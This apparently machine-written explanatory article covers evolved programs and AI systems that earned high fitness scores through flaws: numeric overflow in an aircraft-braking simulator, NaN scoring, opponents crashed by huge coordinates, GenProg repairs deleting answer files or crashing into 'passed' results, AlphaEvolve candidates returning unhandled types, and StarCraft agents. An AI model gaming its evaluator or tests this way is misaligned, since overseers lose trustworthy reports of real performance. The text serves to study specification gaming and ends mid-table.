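# Evolved solutions that score by numerical overflow or by crashing the evaluator

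## Fitness scores, computer arithmetic and the gap between score and goal

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that improve a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. In each round, a program gives every candidate a score, called its fitness, and builds the next population from altered copies of the high scorers. Engineers have used these methods to design lenses, control robots and repair faulty software. Occasionally a candidate gets an excellent score for a bad reason, such as a number in a simulator growing too large for its format, a formula dividing by zero, an opponent running out of memory, or the scoring program itself failing and the failure being counted as success.

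Many of the best-known cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), for which Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Most of the stories came from the people who had done the work, which makes them more credible. But several were about twenty years old and had been passed on mainly by word of mouth, which Lehman and colleagues describe as prone to error. A sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), collected 26 more from reinforcement learning, language models and other kinds of machine learning, so the problem is not limited to evolution.

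### One round of the search

A standard classroom exercise from David Goldberg's 1989 textbook, reproduced in the lecture slides *Genetic Algorithms*, illustrates the whole procedure on a small problem. The task is to find the whole number between 0 and 31 that has the largest square. The answer is obviously 31, so it is easy to check what the search is doing. Each candidate is a string of five bits, so 01101 stands for 13, and the first population has four candidates.

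The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its fitness. Here it only squares a number. Selection then fills the four places for parents with four random draws, in which each string's chance of being drawn is proportional to its fitness.

| String | Number | Fitness | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49% | 1.97 | 2 |
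| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 31% | 1.23 | 1 |

The algorithm next pairs the parents and swaps the ends of each pair's strings. *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm*, a school handout, works through the same numbers. Cutting 01101 and 11000 after the fourth bit gives 01100 and 11001, and cutting 11000 and 10011 after the second gives 11011 and 10000. In decimal, the new population is 12, 25, 27 and 16. Its average fitness is 438.5, up from about 293, and its best is 729, up from 576. A second operator, mutation, alters single bits. The evaluator then scores the new strings, and the next round begins.

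Selection in this example uses only the four fitness values. Suppose a fault made the evaluator return 1,000,000 for the string 01000. Its chance of being picked in each draw would rise from 5% to 99.9%. With a probability of about 99.6%, it would take all four places, and the string for 24, a much better answer, would be gone after one round. No correctly scored string could compete, since the largest possible square is 961. Many systems select by rank or by small tournaments instead of by share of total fitness. In those systems the size of the lead doesn't matter, so a false score of 962 would have the same effect as a false score of 1,000,000.

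In real applications the evaluator is much larger. In genetic programming, where the candidates are computer programs or formulas, it has to execute each one, and it may include a physics simulator, a set of opponents or a folder of test files. Any of these can have a flaw. The same holds for newer systems in which a language model writes the altered copies. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves Python code, the user supplies an evaluation function that the system calls for every candidate and cannot modify, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which reports mathematical work done with AlphaEvolve, says that the system "optimizes whatever objective" the scoring code measures. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the first step of the AlphaEvolve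 pipeline as one in which a human must design an "unhackable evaluator". Preventing changes to the evaluator's code is not enough to make it unhackable, because some AlphaEvolve candidates have scored well by returning a value of a type that the evaluation function was not written to handle.

### Goal and proxy

The goal is what the designers want, and the proxy is the measured score that stands for it. The two coincide in the exercise with squares, but they almost never do in practice. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to learn to move across the ground, and used their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds as the fitness score. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over. They scored well without any overflow or crash, because Sims had measured only speed and falling is a fast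 way to cover ground for ten seconds.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the common one-sentence version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) more carefully describe a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

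The kind that matters most for overflow and division by zero is the one they call extremal, or extremal divergence here. The relation between proxy and goal that held in ordinary cases no longer holds at extreme values. How much of the goal is lost depends, among other things, on how likely very large errors are. One of their illustrations is a wind gauge that may read too low above the wind speed it was designed for, so a table linking its readings to storm damage is sound for ordinary weather but wrong for hurricanes. Computed scores have similar design limits, but anyone can look up exactly where they are.

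### Numbers that do not fit

Computers store most measured quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation, under a 1985 standard called IEEE 754. The usual format, double precision, takes 64 bits. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives its largest finite value as 1.798 × 10^308. Exponentials can exceed this limit even for ordinary inputs. The value of exp(709) is about 8.2 × 10^307, which fits, but exp(710) is about 2.2 × 10^308, which does not. When a result is too large for the format, it overflows, and under the standard's default rounding it becomes a special value, infinity.

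| Format | Largest value | Just past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit signed integer | 32,767 | wraps to −32,768 |
| 32-bit signed integer | 2,147,483,647 | wraps to −2,147,483,648 |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 6.550 × 10^4 | infinity, from exp(12) on |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 3.403 × 10^38 | infinity, from exp(89) on |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 1.798 × 10^308 | infinity, from exp(710) on |

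Later calculations can then use infinity like any other value. *Infinity and NaN*, a page of the GNU C Library's manual, lists some of the rules: 1/0 gives infinity, 2 + ∞ is still infinity, and 4/∞ is 0. If a quantity overflows to infinity and a later step divides by it, the result can therefore be exactly zero, which is the best possible value in a search that rewards small errors or small forces.

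An intermediate step in a calculation can overflow even when the final answer is well within range. Boldo and colleagues give the example of the long side of a right-angled triangle, the square root of x² + y². With x = 1.5 × 2^511 and y = 2^512, the true answer is 5 × 2^510, around 10^154. But y² is 2^1024, just outside the range, so a program that evaluates the formula directly returns infinity.

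Some operations, such as 0/0, ∞ − ∞, 0 × ∞ and the square root of a negative number, have no sensible answer. The standard gives their result as NaN, "not a number", and almost any calculation that takes in a NaN returns another. NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to anything, including itself. A safety check that rejects every score above some limit will therefore let NaN through, and how NaN ranks against ordinary candidates depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison. Converting NaN to an integer can also produce an extreme score. In *Weird Floating-Point Numbers*, a university lecture page, a short program prints a value as "nan" and then returns it as the integer −2,147,483,648. This is the lowest signed 32-bit integer, so no other could beat it in a search where lower is better.

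Computers now generally carry on after an overflow or an undefined result, though some early floating-point systems stopped. Boldo and colleagues think stopping was generally a poor decision, since a long computation may produce thousands of useful outputs and one undefined value, possibly in a place that hardly matters. The processor does raise a flag when something overflows, but they call it almost hopeless to check the flags on modern hardware without losing much speed. Carrying on is reasonable for ordinary scientific work, but in an evaluator it means that a broken calculation will often produce a score when an error message would be better. The behaviour also depends on the programming language and library. In Python, the standard exp(710) stops with an error, while NumPy's version returns infinity and a warning.

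Integers behave differently, because many machines and languages store them in a fixed number of bits and discard whatever does not fit, so the value wraps round like an old car's odometer. In 16 bits, 256 × 256 = 65,536 comes out as 0. Integer division by zero usually crashes the program, according to the lecture page, whereas integer overflow leaves a wrong answer that looks plausible. Suppose the evaluator in the exercise with squares stored fitness in eight bits, which can hold 0 to 255. Every number up to 15 would get its correct square, so tests on those numbers would not reveal the fault. But 24² = 576 would become 64, and 31² = 961, the true best, would become 193. The highest stored score, 228, would belong to 22, and a search with this evaluator would tend to settle there.

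Some code avoids wrapping by clipping, replacing any result past the limit with the limit itself. The score is still wrong, but by less than if it had wrapped.

Memory is another limit. A program that stores a square game board at one byte per cell needs 10 kilobytes for a board of 100 by 100 cells and 10 gigabytes for one of 100,000 by 100,000. If the machine cannot supply that much, the request fails and the program generally stops. The score then depends on whether and how the evaluation code handles a missing answer.

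### Unbounded scores, false perfect scores and default wins

The documented cases include three different outcomes that need different explanations, so the phrase "evolved infinite fitness" describes at most some of them.

If a score is unbounded, with no upper limit (or no lower limit where low scores are good), a single flaw can outweigh any legitimate result, as the false million did above. The clearest example in Lehman and colleagues comes from William Punch, who worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' energy model supplied the fitness, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which is physically impossible. The resulting energies are described only as "very low", so it is unclear whether the model returned minus infinity or a very large negative number.

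A false perfect score is the best possible value on a bounded scale, such as zero error or every test passed, reached through a flaw. The number itself can look normal. In a 1997 aircraft-braking simulation, a force too large for its number format overflowed to zero, and zero force earned full marks. In a program-repair experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and its peers. A whole population can therefore tie for first place, which seldom happens with unbounded scores, and even the best legitimate solution can only join the tie.

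A player wins by default when its opponent crashes or fails to answer. At a student tournament in 1997, in a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory while enlarging their boards to include them. The coordinates of those moves were large numbers, but the score was an ordinary count of wins, and a win by crash counted as much as a win on the board.

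## Case report: an aircraft-braking program that overflowed its simulator

The aircraft-braking case, like most of the older ones, comes from the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. They published a selection of "greatest hits" from the submissions and made the contributors of each chosen story co-authors. The stories cover the work of more than 50 researchers, and the editors describe the collection as fact-checked. It is good evidence that the reported events happened, but not of how often such events happen, because nobody counted the runs that produced no story.

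The selection also favours certain kinds of failure. Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises, meaning outcomes that differ significantly from what the experimenter expected. An exploit that made a candidate look 3% better than it was would pass for ordinary progress and go unreported, while one that gave a perfect score on a hard problem would be much more likely to attract attention. Among flawed evaluators, the collection therefore probably over-represents those that gave extreme scores. The editors think that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises them, but this is a judgement from experience and doesn't give a rate per run.

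The sequel that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026 documents its sources more closely, listing where each anecdote came from. Sixteen of the 26 are new accounts by the scientists involved. The other ten come from interviews and publications, and in some cases the editors asked the researchers for more details. The editors mostly left out staged safety tests and concentrated on behaviour that people came across while working on something else.

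None of the twelve anecdotes in its chapter on reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) involves a numerical overflow or a crashed program. Two come fairly close. In one, researchers trained agents to win small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Scores rose because the agents learned to run outside the area where the simulator let them control their units, at which point the game's own computer player took over and fought for them. In the other, from 2002, an evolved circuit that should have generated a steady 25 kHz signal got a near-perfect score by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The fitness function sampled only two milliseconds of output, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time to pass. The editors chose stories for their interest, and a fixed overflow seldom makes a good story, so the absence of overflows and crashes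 from these twelve is not good evidence that they have become rare.

### The 1997 experiment as told in 2018

Robert Feldt worked at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in the late 1990s and co-authored the 2018 collection. The account is presumably first-hand, but he gave it some twenty years after the event.

Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Feldt used evolutionary search to write control software for the gear that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable, the cable turns two drums, and a computer controls the braking force on the drums. Too little braking lets the aircraft run out of deck, while too much can damage the aircraft or injure the pilot. Feldt expected the search to need many generations.

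The evolutionary algorithm produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for simulated heavy bombers. This was suspicious, and since no bug could be found in the algorithm, the physics simulator seemed the most likely source of the problem. The fault was in how the simulator calculated the force when the aircraft's hook catches the cable. Some programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes took it to be zero. Zero force means no strain on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so these programs earned a perfect score, although Lehman and colleagues call the solution exceedingly poor.

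The fault was noticeable because the programs got perfect scores on a hard problem so quickly. If they had appeared in the 150th generation, after long, gradual improvement, they might have looked like the success Feldt was hoping for. A quick perfect score on an easier problem would also have seemed plausible.

### The arresting system and its penalties

Feldt published his experiments with an aircraft-arresting system in 1998 and 1999. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), his main aim was to produce many different programs for the same job, rather than to design better brakes. Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes run three programs side by side and take a majority vote. If each program fails on 5% of landings, independently of the others, the majority fails on only about 0.7%. The advantage shrinks if the programs tend to fail on the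 same landings, and programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Feldt sought to get variety with little effort by running a genetic programming system many times with different settings.

The paper's system has the same cable and two drums as the one in the 2018 account, but it is on a runway. It has to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, with up to 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. The main requirements come from a US Air Force specification for portable arresting gear.

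| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance (overrun) | 335 metres |
| Force in the cable or tape | 360 kN |
| Retardation, the deceleration the pilot feels | 2.8 g |
| Force on the aircraft's hook | the aircraft's structural limit, which varies with mass and speed |

The aircraft should also stop as near as possible to a target distance. Bringing the most energetic aircraft to rest within 335 metres takes an average retarding force of at least 263 kN (the energy divided by the distance). A simulated landing in which such an aircraft stops within that distance and the largest force is zero is therefore physically impossible, and comparing the energy with force times distance would expose it.

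To evaluate the programs, Feldt translated an existing simulator from C into Java. The simulator uses a simple mechanical model and recalculates the aircraft's position, speed, deceleration and forces every 62.5 milliseconds. It ignores the inertia of the hydraulics and any bouncing caused by the tape stretching. The evolved program runs once for every ten metres of cable. It receives the length of cable unwound so far and the drums' turning speed, and it returns the brake pressure for the next ten metres. Feldt mentioned no upper limit on that pressure.

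A program receives penalties for each simulated landing under the four headings in the table, so lower scores are better and a perfect program would score zero. If the aircraft passes 335 metres, the program receives 80% of the maximum overrun penalty, plus up to another 20% depending on how fast the aircraft is still moving at that point. The speed component lets the search distinguish programs that nearly stopped the aircraft from those that barely slowed it. The other three headings work in a similar way, and the maximum penalty for retardation was 1,000 or 2,000 depending on the run. The program's fitness is the sum of its penalties under all four headings over 25 test landings.

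In half of the settings, a program also received a much smaller penalty, at most 30 per heading, for results that were within the limits but not ideal. Without these small penalties, any program that keeps within every limit scores exactly zero, so the score doesn't separate ideal programs from adequate ones. With them, a program can score zero only if the aircraft stops exactly at the target distance. If the small penalties for force also grew from zero upwards, as seems likely, every real stop would have added to the total, so an exact zero would have been a sign that the score was not legitimate.

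The published search was large for its time. Feldt's 1999 paper, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, lists a population of 1,000 programs, 200 generations and tournaments of five, in which the computer picks five programs at random and the best becomes a parent. If the system scored every program in every generation, one run involved 200,000 evaluations and 5 million simulated landings. At that rate, the 1998 experiment's 80 runs, which took five days, simulated around 900 landings a second, too many for anyone to watch.

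Tournaments of five also spread a false perfect score quickly. A program without the false score can win a tournament only if all five entrants lack it, so if q is the share of the population without it, the expected share without it in the next generation is q to the fifth power. If one program in 1,000 has the false score at the start, the share with it grows as follows.

| Generations after the first exploit | Expected share with the false score |
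|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 5 | 96% |

The real figures would be somewhat lower, because crossover and mutation break some of the copies, and a lone exploit can by chance never be picked for a tournament. It is unknown whether Feldt used the same settings in 1997. But with similar settings, an exploit that appeared in the first few generations would have filled the population by about the tenth, which fits the 2018 account of near-perfect results almost from the start.

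### What the published programs achieved

Feldt's published results are very different from those near-perfect scores. Feldt tested the best program from each of the 80 runs on 10,000 simulated landings, spread evenly over the permitted masses and speeds. A program failed a landing if it broke any of the four limits.

| Programs | Average failures out of 10,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best program | 392 | 96.08% |
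| Ten best programs | 554 | 94.46% |
| All 80 programs | 1,299 | 87.01% |
| Worst program | 3,609 | 63.91% |

The programs tended to brake light, fast aircraft too sharply, probably because they had no good estimate of the aircraft's mass, and they sometimes failed to stop the most energetic aircraft in time. Their failures also tended to overlap, with 79 of the 80 programs failing on the same 22 landings. If the ten best programs had failed independently, a majority vote among three of them would have failed on roughly 90 landings in 10,000. The largest improvement Feldt found among all 120 possible trios was from 559 failures for the trio's best member to 444 for the majority vote.

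The 1999 paper used a larger set of 400 programs for the same system and reached similar main conclusions. Many programs broke the 2.8 g retardation limit for light, fast aircraft, though often only slightly. None broke the limit on cable force, which Feldt read as a possible sign that the cable was stronger than it needed to be. A simulator that underestimated cable force would have given the same result, but there is no particular reason to suspect this, since the simulator registered many excessive hook forces and retardations.

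Three years later, in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, Feldt (2002) concluded that the task had proved too hard for the evolutionary algorithm, although the results were useful for mapping which landings were difficult. Lehman and colleagues trace some of Feldt's later ideas about using evolution to test software back to the overflow. The thesis does include a system that evolves test cases, but when Feldt explains the basis for that system in the abstract and conclusions, he cites a theory of how developers refine their understanding of a program and does not mention a braking simulator.

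These results help check the 2018 account because the 10,000 landings ran in the same simulator as the evolution. Extra landings can expose a program that only suits the 25 it evolved on, but an exploit of the simulator would work just as well in the test. If the overflow had still been there and easy to find, at least some of the 80 programs should have come close to 10,000 successes, but none did. It is much more likely that the fault was gone by then than that 80 runs of 200 generations all missed something an earlier run had found almost immediately.

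### Differences between the account and the papers

The aircraft carrier in the 2018 account is almost certainly a slip or a simplification, because in both papers the gear is on a runway and the specification comes from the Air Force. The heavy bombers are also doubtful, because the published range stops at 25 tonnes, well below the weight of a modern heavy bomber. Neither detail matters much to whether a force overflowed, but they show that the story had changed a little in twenty years, and the description of the arithmetic may have changed too.

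The more important difference is that Feldt did not mention an overflow in the 1998 or 1999 paper, or in the abstract, discussion or conclusions of the thesis. The 1998 paper refers readers to a longer technical report, *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Generate Multiple Software Variants* (Feldt, 1998), for details of the penalties. The report's abstract summarises the same 80 programs and 10,000 test cases, also without mentioning an overflow. If he recorded the overflow at the time, it is most likely in the body of that report.

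The lack of any mention is weaker evidence against the story than it may seem, because researchers commonly fix a fault like this during preparation and report only the experiment that follows. Lehman and colleagues say they collected the anecdotes partly because such surprises rarely make it into papers. In the 1998 paper, Feldt also justified trying a high mutation rate by referring to "initial experiments" that he did not otherwise describe. A 1997 overflow could have happened during those experiments.

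In the same paper, Feldt warned that it was crucial for the evaluation environment to be free of errors, and he called it "a single point of failure". Such an error would be especially awkward for his project, which tried to make programs that fail independently, because it would affect all 80 programs at once and a majority vote would not correct it. The warning would make sense from someone who had recently found such a fault, but any careful engineer might give it, so it adds only a little support.

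Something of this kind quite likely happened, since the person who ran the experiment was among those who told the story and nothing in his papers contradicts the main point. But the published numbers do not confirm it, and the mechanism is much less certain than the event.

### Possible routes from a huge force to zero

Lehman and colleagues attribute the zero to numbers too large to store in memory, which they say "roll-over" to zero. Integers can do this, but a floating-point force that overflowed would become infinity, and a simple check against the 360 kN limit would then give the program its full penalty. Feldt described the evolved programs as using floating-point numbers but did not give the number types inside the simulator, so the explanations that follow are reconstructed from the general rules of computer arithmetic. Those rules differ between C and Java, and the 1997 runs may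 have used either the C or the Java version of the simulator.

A program could easily have requested an absurd pressure. Half of the published settings allowed the exponential function, and exp(exp(10)) is too large for double precision, so two nested exponentials of the cable length would overflow as soon as ten metres had unwound. Repeated multiplication can also overflow, since squaring 335 seven times gives about 10^323. Physically meaningful forces are far smaller. Stopping a 25-tonne aircraft with the maximum energy within one 62.5-millisecond step would take about 34 million newtons, which is about 93 times the cable limit but well within the range of a 32-bit integer.

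The perfect score is still puzzling, because if the simulator had really applied a force of zero, the aircraft would have rolled past 335 metres and the program would have incurred the overrun penalty. Either the 1997 fitness function had no such penalty, or the force the simulator recorded differed from whatever stopped the aircraft.

| Possible route | Recorded force | Escapes the overrun penalty? |
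|---|---|---|
| The simulator stores the force in a fixed-width integer, which wraps | usually not zero, but often below the limit | only if the motion uses the unwrapped force |
| A later step divides by an overflowed value | zero | only if the motion uses a different value |
| Java converts a NaN force to an integer | zero | only if the motion uses a different value |
| The force is NaN and never replaces a starting maximum of zero | zero | yes, if NaN also reaches the position and speed |

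The integer explanation is closest to the wording of the account. If the simulator stored forces in kilonewtons in a signed 16-bit integer, only multiples of 65,536 kN would wrap to exactly zero. Most other large forces would wrap to nonzero numbers, about half of them negative. A negative force is also below the limit, so a little over half of all wrapped forces would escape the cable penalty. This would match the statement that the force was only "sometimes" zero, if "zero" loosely means "no penalty".

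Java makes simple wrapping less likely, because converting a huge floating-point number to a 32-bit integer gives the largest such integer, 2,147,483,647. Wrapping would need a further step, such as a conversion to 16 bits, which turns that integer into −1. In C, the result of converting a number that doesn't fit is undefined, so a C version could have produced almost anything. Java also converts NaN to 0, while a C program may return a large negative integer.

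A recorded maximum can also stay at zero without any integers being involved. To find the largest force during a landing, a program typically starts with a maximum of zero and replaces it whenever a new force is greater. If the force is NaN from the beginning, that comparison always fails and the maximum stays at zero. NaN could plausibly arise when the hook catches the cable, which is where the 2018 account places the fault. The cable then lies straight across the runway, so none of its tension pulls the aircraft backwards yet. A simulator that multiplies the tension by the fraction pulling backwards, which is zero, would get NaN whenever the pressure was infinite.

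NaN would then pass into the aircraft's speed and position. A loop that runs while the speed is greater than zero would end at once, and the checks on force, retardation and whether the position is beyond 335 metres would all come out false. The program would incur none of the large penalties, and in the settings without small penalties its total would be exactly zero. With the small penalties, the distance from the target would also be NaN, so the total would probably be NaN, and the program's success would depend on how the tournament code compared NaN with other scores.

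This last route explains more than the others, since it accounts for the zero force, the missing overrun penalty and the connection with the hook. But it requires several guesses about code that Feldt never published, and it doesn't match the description of numbers rolling over. The source code of the 1997 simulator would settle the question.

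## Case reports: crashed opponents and scoring programs that failed

The crashes at the 1997 five-in-a-row tournament are easier to explain than the zero force in the aircraft simulator, because Lehman and colleagues identify a shortage of memory as the cause. Simple arithmetic also shows that it would have taken little to cause the failure.

### The far-away opening move

The tournament was the final project of a graduate artificial intelligence course that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. The programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on a board with no edges, where a player needs five marks in a line to win. Students could use any technique, and most submitted programs that search through possible moves.

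One entry was a neural network evolved with SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution). Miikkulainen and David Moriarty had already used SANE to evolve players of Othello, which is played on an 8 by 8 board. Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen also applied it to Go in *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*. With no built-in knowledge of Go, their networks could beat a simple computer opponent on a 9 by 9 board after a few hundred generations.

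On a fixed board, a designer can give the network one output unit per square and play the legal square with the highest output. That takes 64 units for Othello and 81 for the small Go board, but an infinite board would need infinitely many. The tournament entry instead used its outputs to encode a move's coordinates, and its output units had an exponential activation function. Many units squeeze their input into a narrow range, such as 0 to 1. An exponential unit with input x produces e^x, so inputs from 0 to 5 cover coordinates from 1 to about 148. This was a sensible way to reach both near and distant cells, but the outputs had no practical upper limit.

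The network opened the game with a move at enormous coordinates. Lehman and colleagues call such moves "non-existent", although they were presumably legal on an endless board. The rival programs stored the board as a grid and crashed because they could not expand it that far. Each crash counted as a forfeit in the tournament.

Lehman and colleagues don't say how much memory the machines had. If they had 64 MB, for example, a square board 8,192 cells wide would have filled it at one byte per cell. Since e^9 is about 8,103, an input of about 9 to each output unit would have produced a move whose board took up 98% of the memory, leaving too little for the operating system and the player's own code.

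| Input to each output unit | Coordinate | Bytes for a square board of that width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 22 thousand |
| 7 | 1,097 | 1.2 million |
| 9 | 8,103 | 66 million |
| 11 | 59,874 | 3.6 billion |
| 13 | 442,413 | 196 billion |

Each extra unit of input multiplies the memory needed by e², or about 7.4, so larger machines would have helped very little. At one byte per cell, a 64 MB machine would be full at an input of about 9, and a 64 GB machine, with about a thousand times the memory, at about 12.5. Using four bytes per cell would lower the threshold on the 64 MB machine to about 8.3.

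Storing the board as a list of occupied cells would have helped much more, because the far-away move would then have needed only a few bytes. The opening was a bad move against any rival that survived it, since a lone mark thousands of cells away is useless for building a line of five and gives the rival a free turn. The growing grid was still a reasonable design, because marks stay close together in ordinary games. Gomocup, a tournament for five-in-a-row programs, avoids the problem in its "caro" event by using a fixed board of 15 by 15 cells, which needs 225 bytes at one byte per cell. The organisers also set a memory limit of 350 MB.

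### What the evolved player needed to know

The evolved player needed no model of its rivals' memory, because selection depended only on which player won. If a network's connections happened to send large inputs to its output units, the opponent crashed, the network won, and selection favoured its parts in the next generation. The exponential units made this easier, because raising the input from 5 to 10 moves the mark from 148 to 22,026. A unit whose output was proportional to its input would have needed about 150 times the input for the same change. Because a crash on the first move ended the game, the network could win even if it played five-in-a-row very badly.

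For selection to work this way, some of the opponents during evolution must have crashed too. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "discovered" that the far-away move led to many wins, which suggests that some did, but they don't identify the opponents. The network may have evolved against classmates' programs, or against a test opponent with the same kind of growing grid. The large coordinates may instead have appeared for some other reason and only begun to win games at the tournament, in which case the exponential units would explain the move more than selection does.

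As in the aircraft case, the known account dates from two decades after the event. Lehman and colleagues cite papers on SANE but no record of the tournament, and they give the number of wins only as "a lot". However, Miikkulainen and Moriarty are both co-authors, so people close to the event had a chance to correct the story. The mechanism is also plausible without guessing at unpublished code, since any programmer can reproduce this kind of crash by asking for a large enough grid. This explanation therefore deserves more confidence than the one for the aircraft case, though the details of how the move evolved remain unclear.

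### A contest in which crashing the rival is the aim

In some contests, crashing an opponent counts as good play. In *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024), Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues evolved programs for CodeGuru Xtreme, a yearly competition for high-school students based on the 1984 programming game Core War. The entries, called survivors, are programs of at most 512 bytes that share 64 KB of simulated memory and take turns executing instructions. A survivor is eliminated if it executes an illegal instruction or tries to use memory outside the shared area and its own stack, so the usual way to win is to overwrite a rival's code, causing it to fail. The game provides a "heavy bombing" instruction that writes 256 bytes at once.

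The last program still running gets one point. If several are still running after 200,000 rounds, they share the point. Maliukov and colleagues evolved a separate opponent for each past winner of the competition, without giving the search access to the winner's source code. They scored every candidate over 200 battles.

Their clearest example is Zorg, the 2012 winner. Zorg stored code it needed later at memory address zero. After about 100 generations, the evolved programs were overwriting that address, and they went on to beat Zorg in about 70% of battles with a fragment much shorter than Zorg's code. The evolved programs beat almost 78% of all past winners, where beating a winner means averaging more than half a point per battle against it.

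Besides rewarding wins, Maliukov and colleagues gave small rewards for lasting longer and for writing to more of the shared memory, to guide the search before any candidate could win. Candidates could have evolved to maximize these rewards instead of winning, but wins counted for far more. Winning every battle added 2 to a candidate's fitness, while running for all 200,000 rounds added about 0.11 and writing once to every byte of the memory added about 0.14.

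The victories over Zorg worked much like those at the Texas tournament. In both, an evolved player left its rival unable to use its memory properly, the rival stopped, and the player won. The search needed only the scores to find the weakness. The organisers' aims differed, however. Miikkulainen's students were presumably supposed to write programs that played five-in-a-row well, so a crash was an exploit. In a course on writing programs that survive unusual input, the same opening move would have been a fair test. A CodeGuru survivor could also go beyond what its organisers wanted, for example by crashing the Java program that runs the battles and receiving the point because no rival was left on record.

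NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar criterion in November 2025 when it discussed language models that cheat on evaluations. NIST considers the evaluator's intent decisive in judging whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule in the task prompt or should have understood what the task required. This criterion suits evolved programs well because it does not require judging what a program intended.

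### GenProg and the missing answers

At the Texas tournament, the scoring rule rewarded the player that made its rivals fail. In the best-known cases from program repair, the scoring code itself failed. These cases come from GenProg, which uses genetic programming to fix bugs in existing software. The user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. GenProg makes altered versions of the program by deleting, copying and rearranging parts of it, and scores each version by the tests it passes. The search succeeds when a version passes every test.

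Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, described the system's embarrassing results in a 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. His account is better evidence than a story told after twenty years, because the work was recent and he was criticising his own system. His slides start with nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in its code for POST requests, which send data to the server. Five tests covered ordinary behaviour, such as fetching a page, but none checked whether POST still worked. The scoring code ran correctly, and GenProg's repair removed the ability to handle POST requests altogether. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair.

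The sorting case is closer to a scoring failure. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. The repaired program always returned an empty list. A test for order typically compares each number with the next one and fails if any pair is the wrong way round. An empty list has no pairs, so it passes. For the input 3, 1, 2, the same test would also accept the single number 7 or the list 1, 1, 1. A proper test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

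In another experiment, the test compared each candidate's output with the correct output, stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers.

In Weimer's slightly different version, GenProg's fix deleted the trusted output and printed nothing, which suggests that the test treated a missing file as an empty one. A candidate would then have to print nothing to match, which doesn't explain why every other candidate also passed, unless they printed nothing too. A test that counted differences would explain it better. The Unix diff command reports a missing file through a separate error channel and lists no differences, so a script that counted the listed differences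 would get zero whatever the candidate printed. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues give the test code, so this is only a guess.

Lehman and colleagues cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, for the deletion, but that paper does not mention it. It does describe conditions in which the deletion could easily have happened. Schulte and colleagues were rearranging low-level machine instructions, and they warned that a candidate could end up executing arbitrary code, so they ran the candidates inside a virtual machine to protect the host computer. They also left two programs out of their comparison because the test set-up did not sufficiently isolate "runaway and ill-behaved variants". A program that already contains an instruction to remove or overwrite a file might need only a small rearrangement to remove or overwrite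 the wrong one.

The populations in that paper had 40 candidates. Suppose the evaluator runs them one after another and the tenth deletes the files. That candidate and the 30 after it get perfect scores, while the first nine keep the scores they earned. The code of any of those 30 would not explain its score, because another candidate caused it. This makes the deletion harder to trace than the far-away move, where the player that benefited also caused the crash.

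### Crashes and early exits that counted as passes

Weimer also described a case in which a crash counted as success. GenProg was repairing PHP, the programming language used for many websites, and ran PHP's tests through a wrapper program. The two used different interpretations of the number that Unix returns when a program ends. As a result, GenProg produced a program that always crashed with a segmentation fault, the error caused by trying to use forbidden memory, and the wrapper recorded this as "test passed".

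The number combines the exit code, which the program sets itself and which is 0 for success by convention, with the signal that killed the program, if one did. On Linux, an exit code of n appears as 256 × n, while a segmentation fault appears as 11, or as 139 if the system also saves a copy of the program's memory. A wrapper finds the exit code by dividing by 256 and ignoring the remainder, but it should first check whether a signal killed the program. If it skips that check, it gets the following results.

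| How the test ended | Number returned | Exit code after dividing by 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 0 | 0 |
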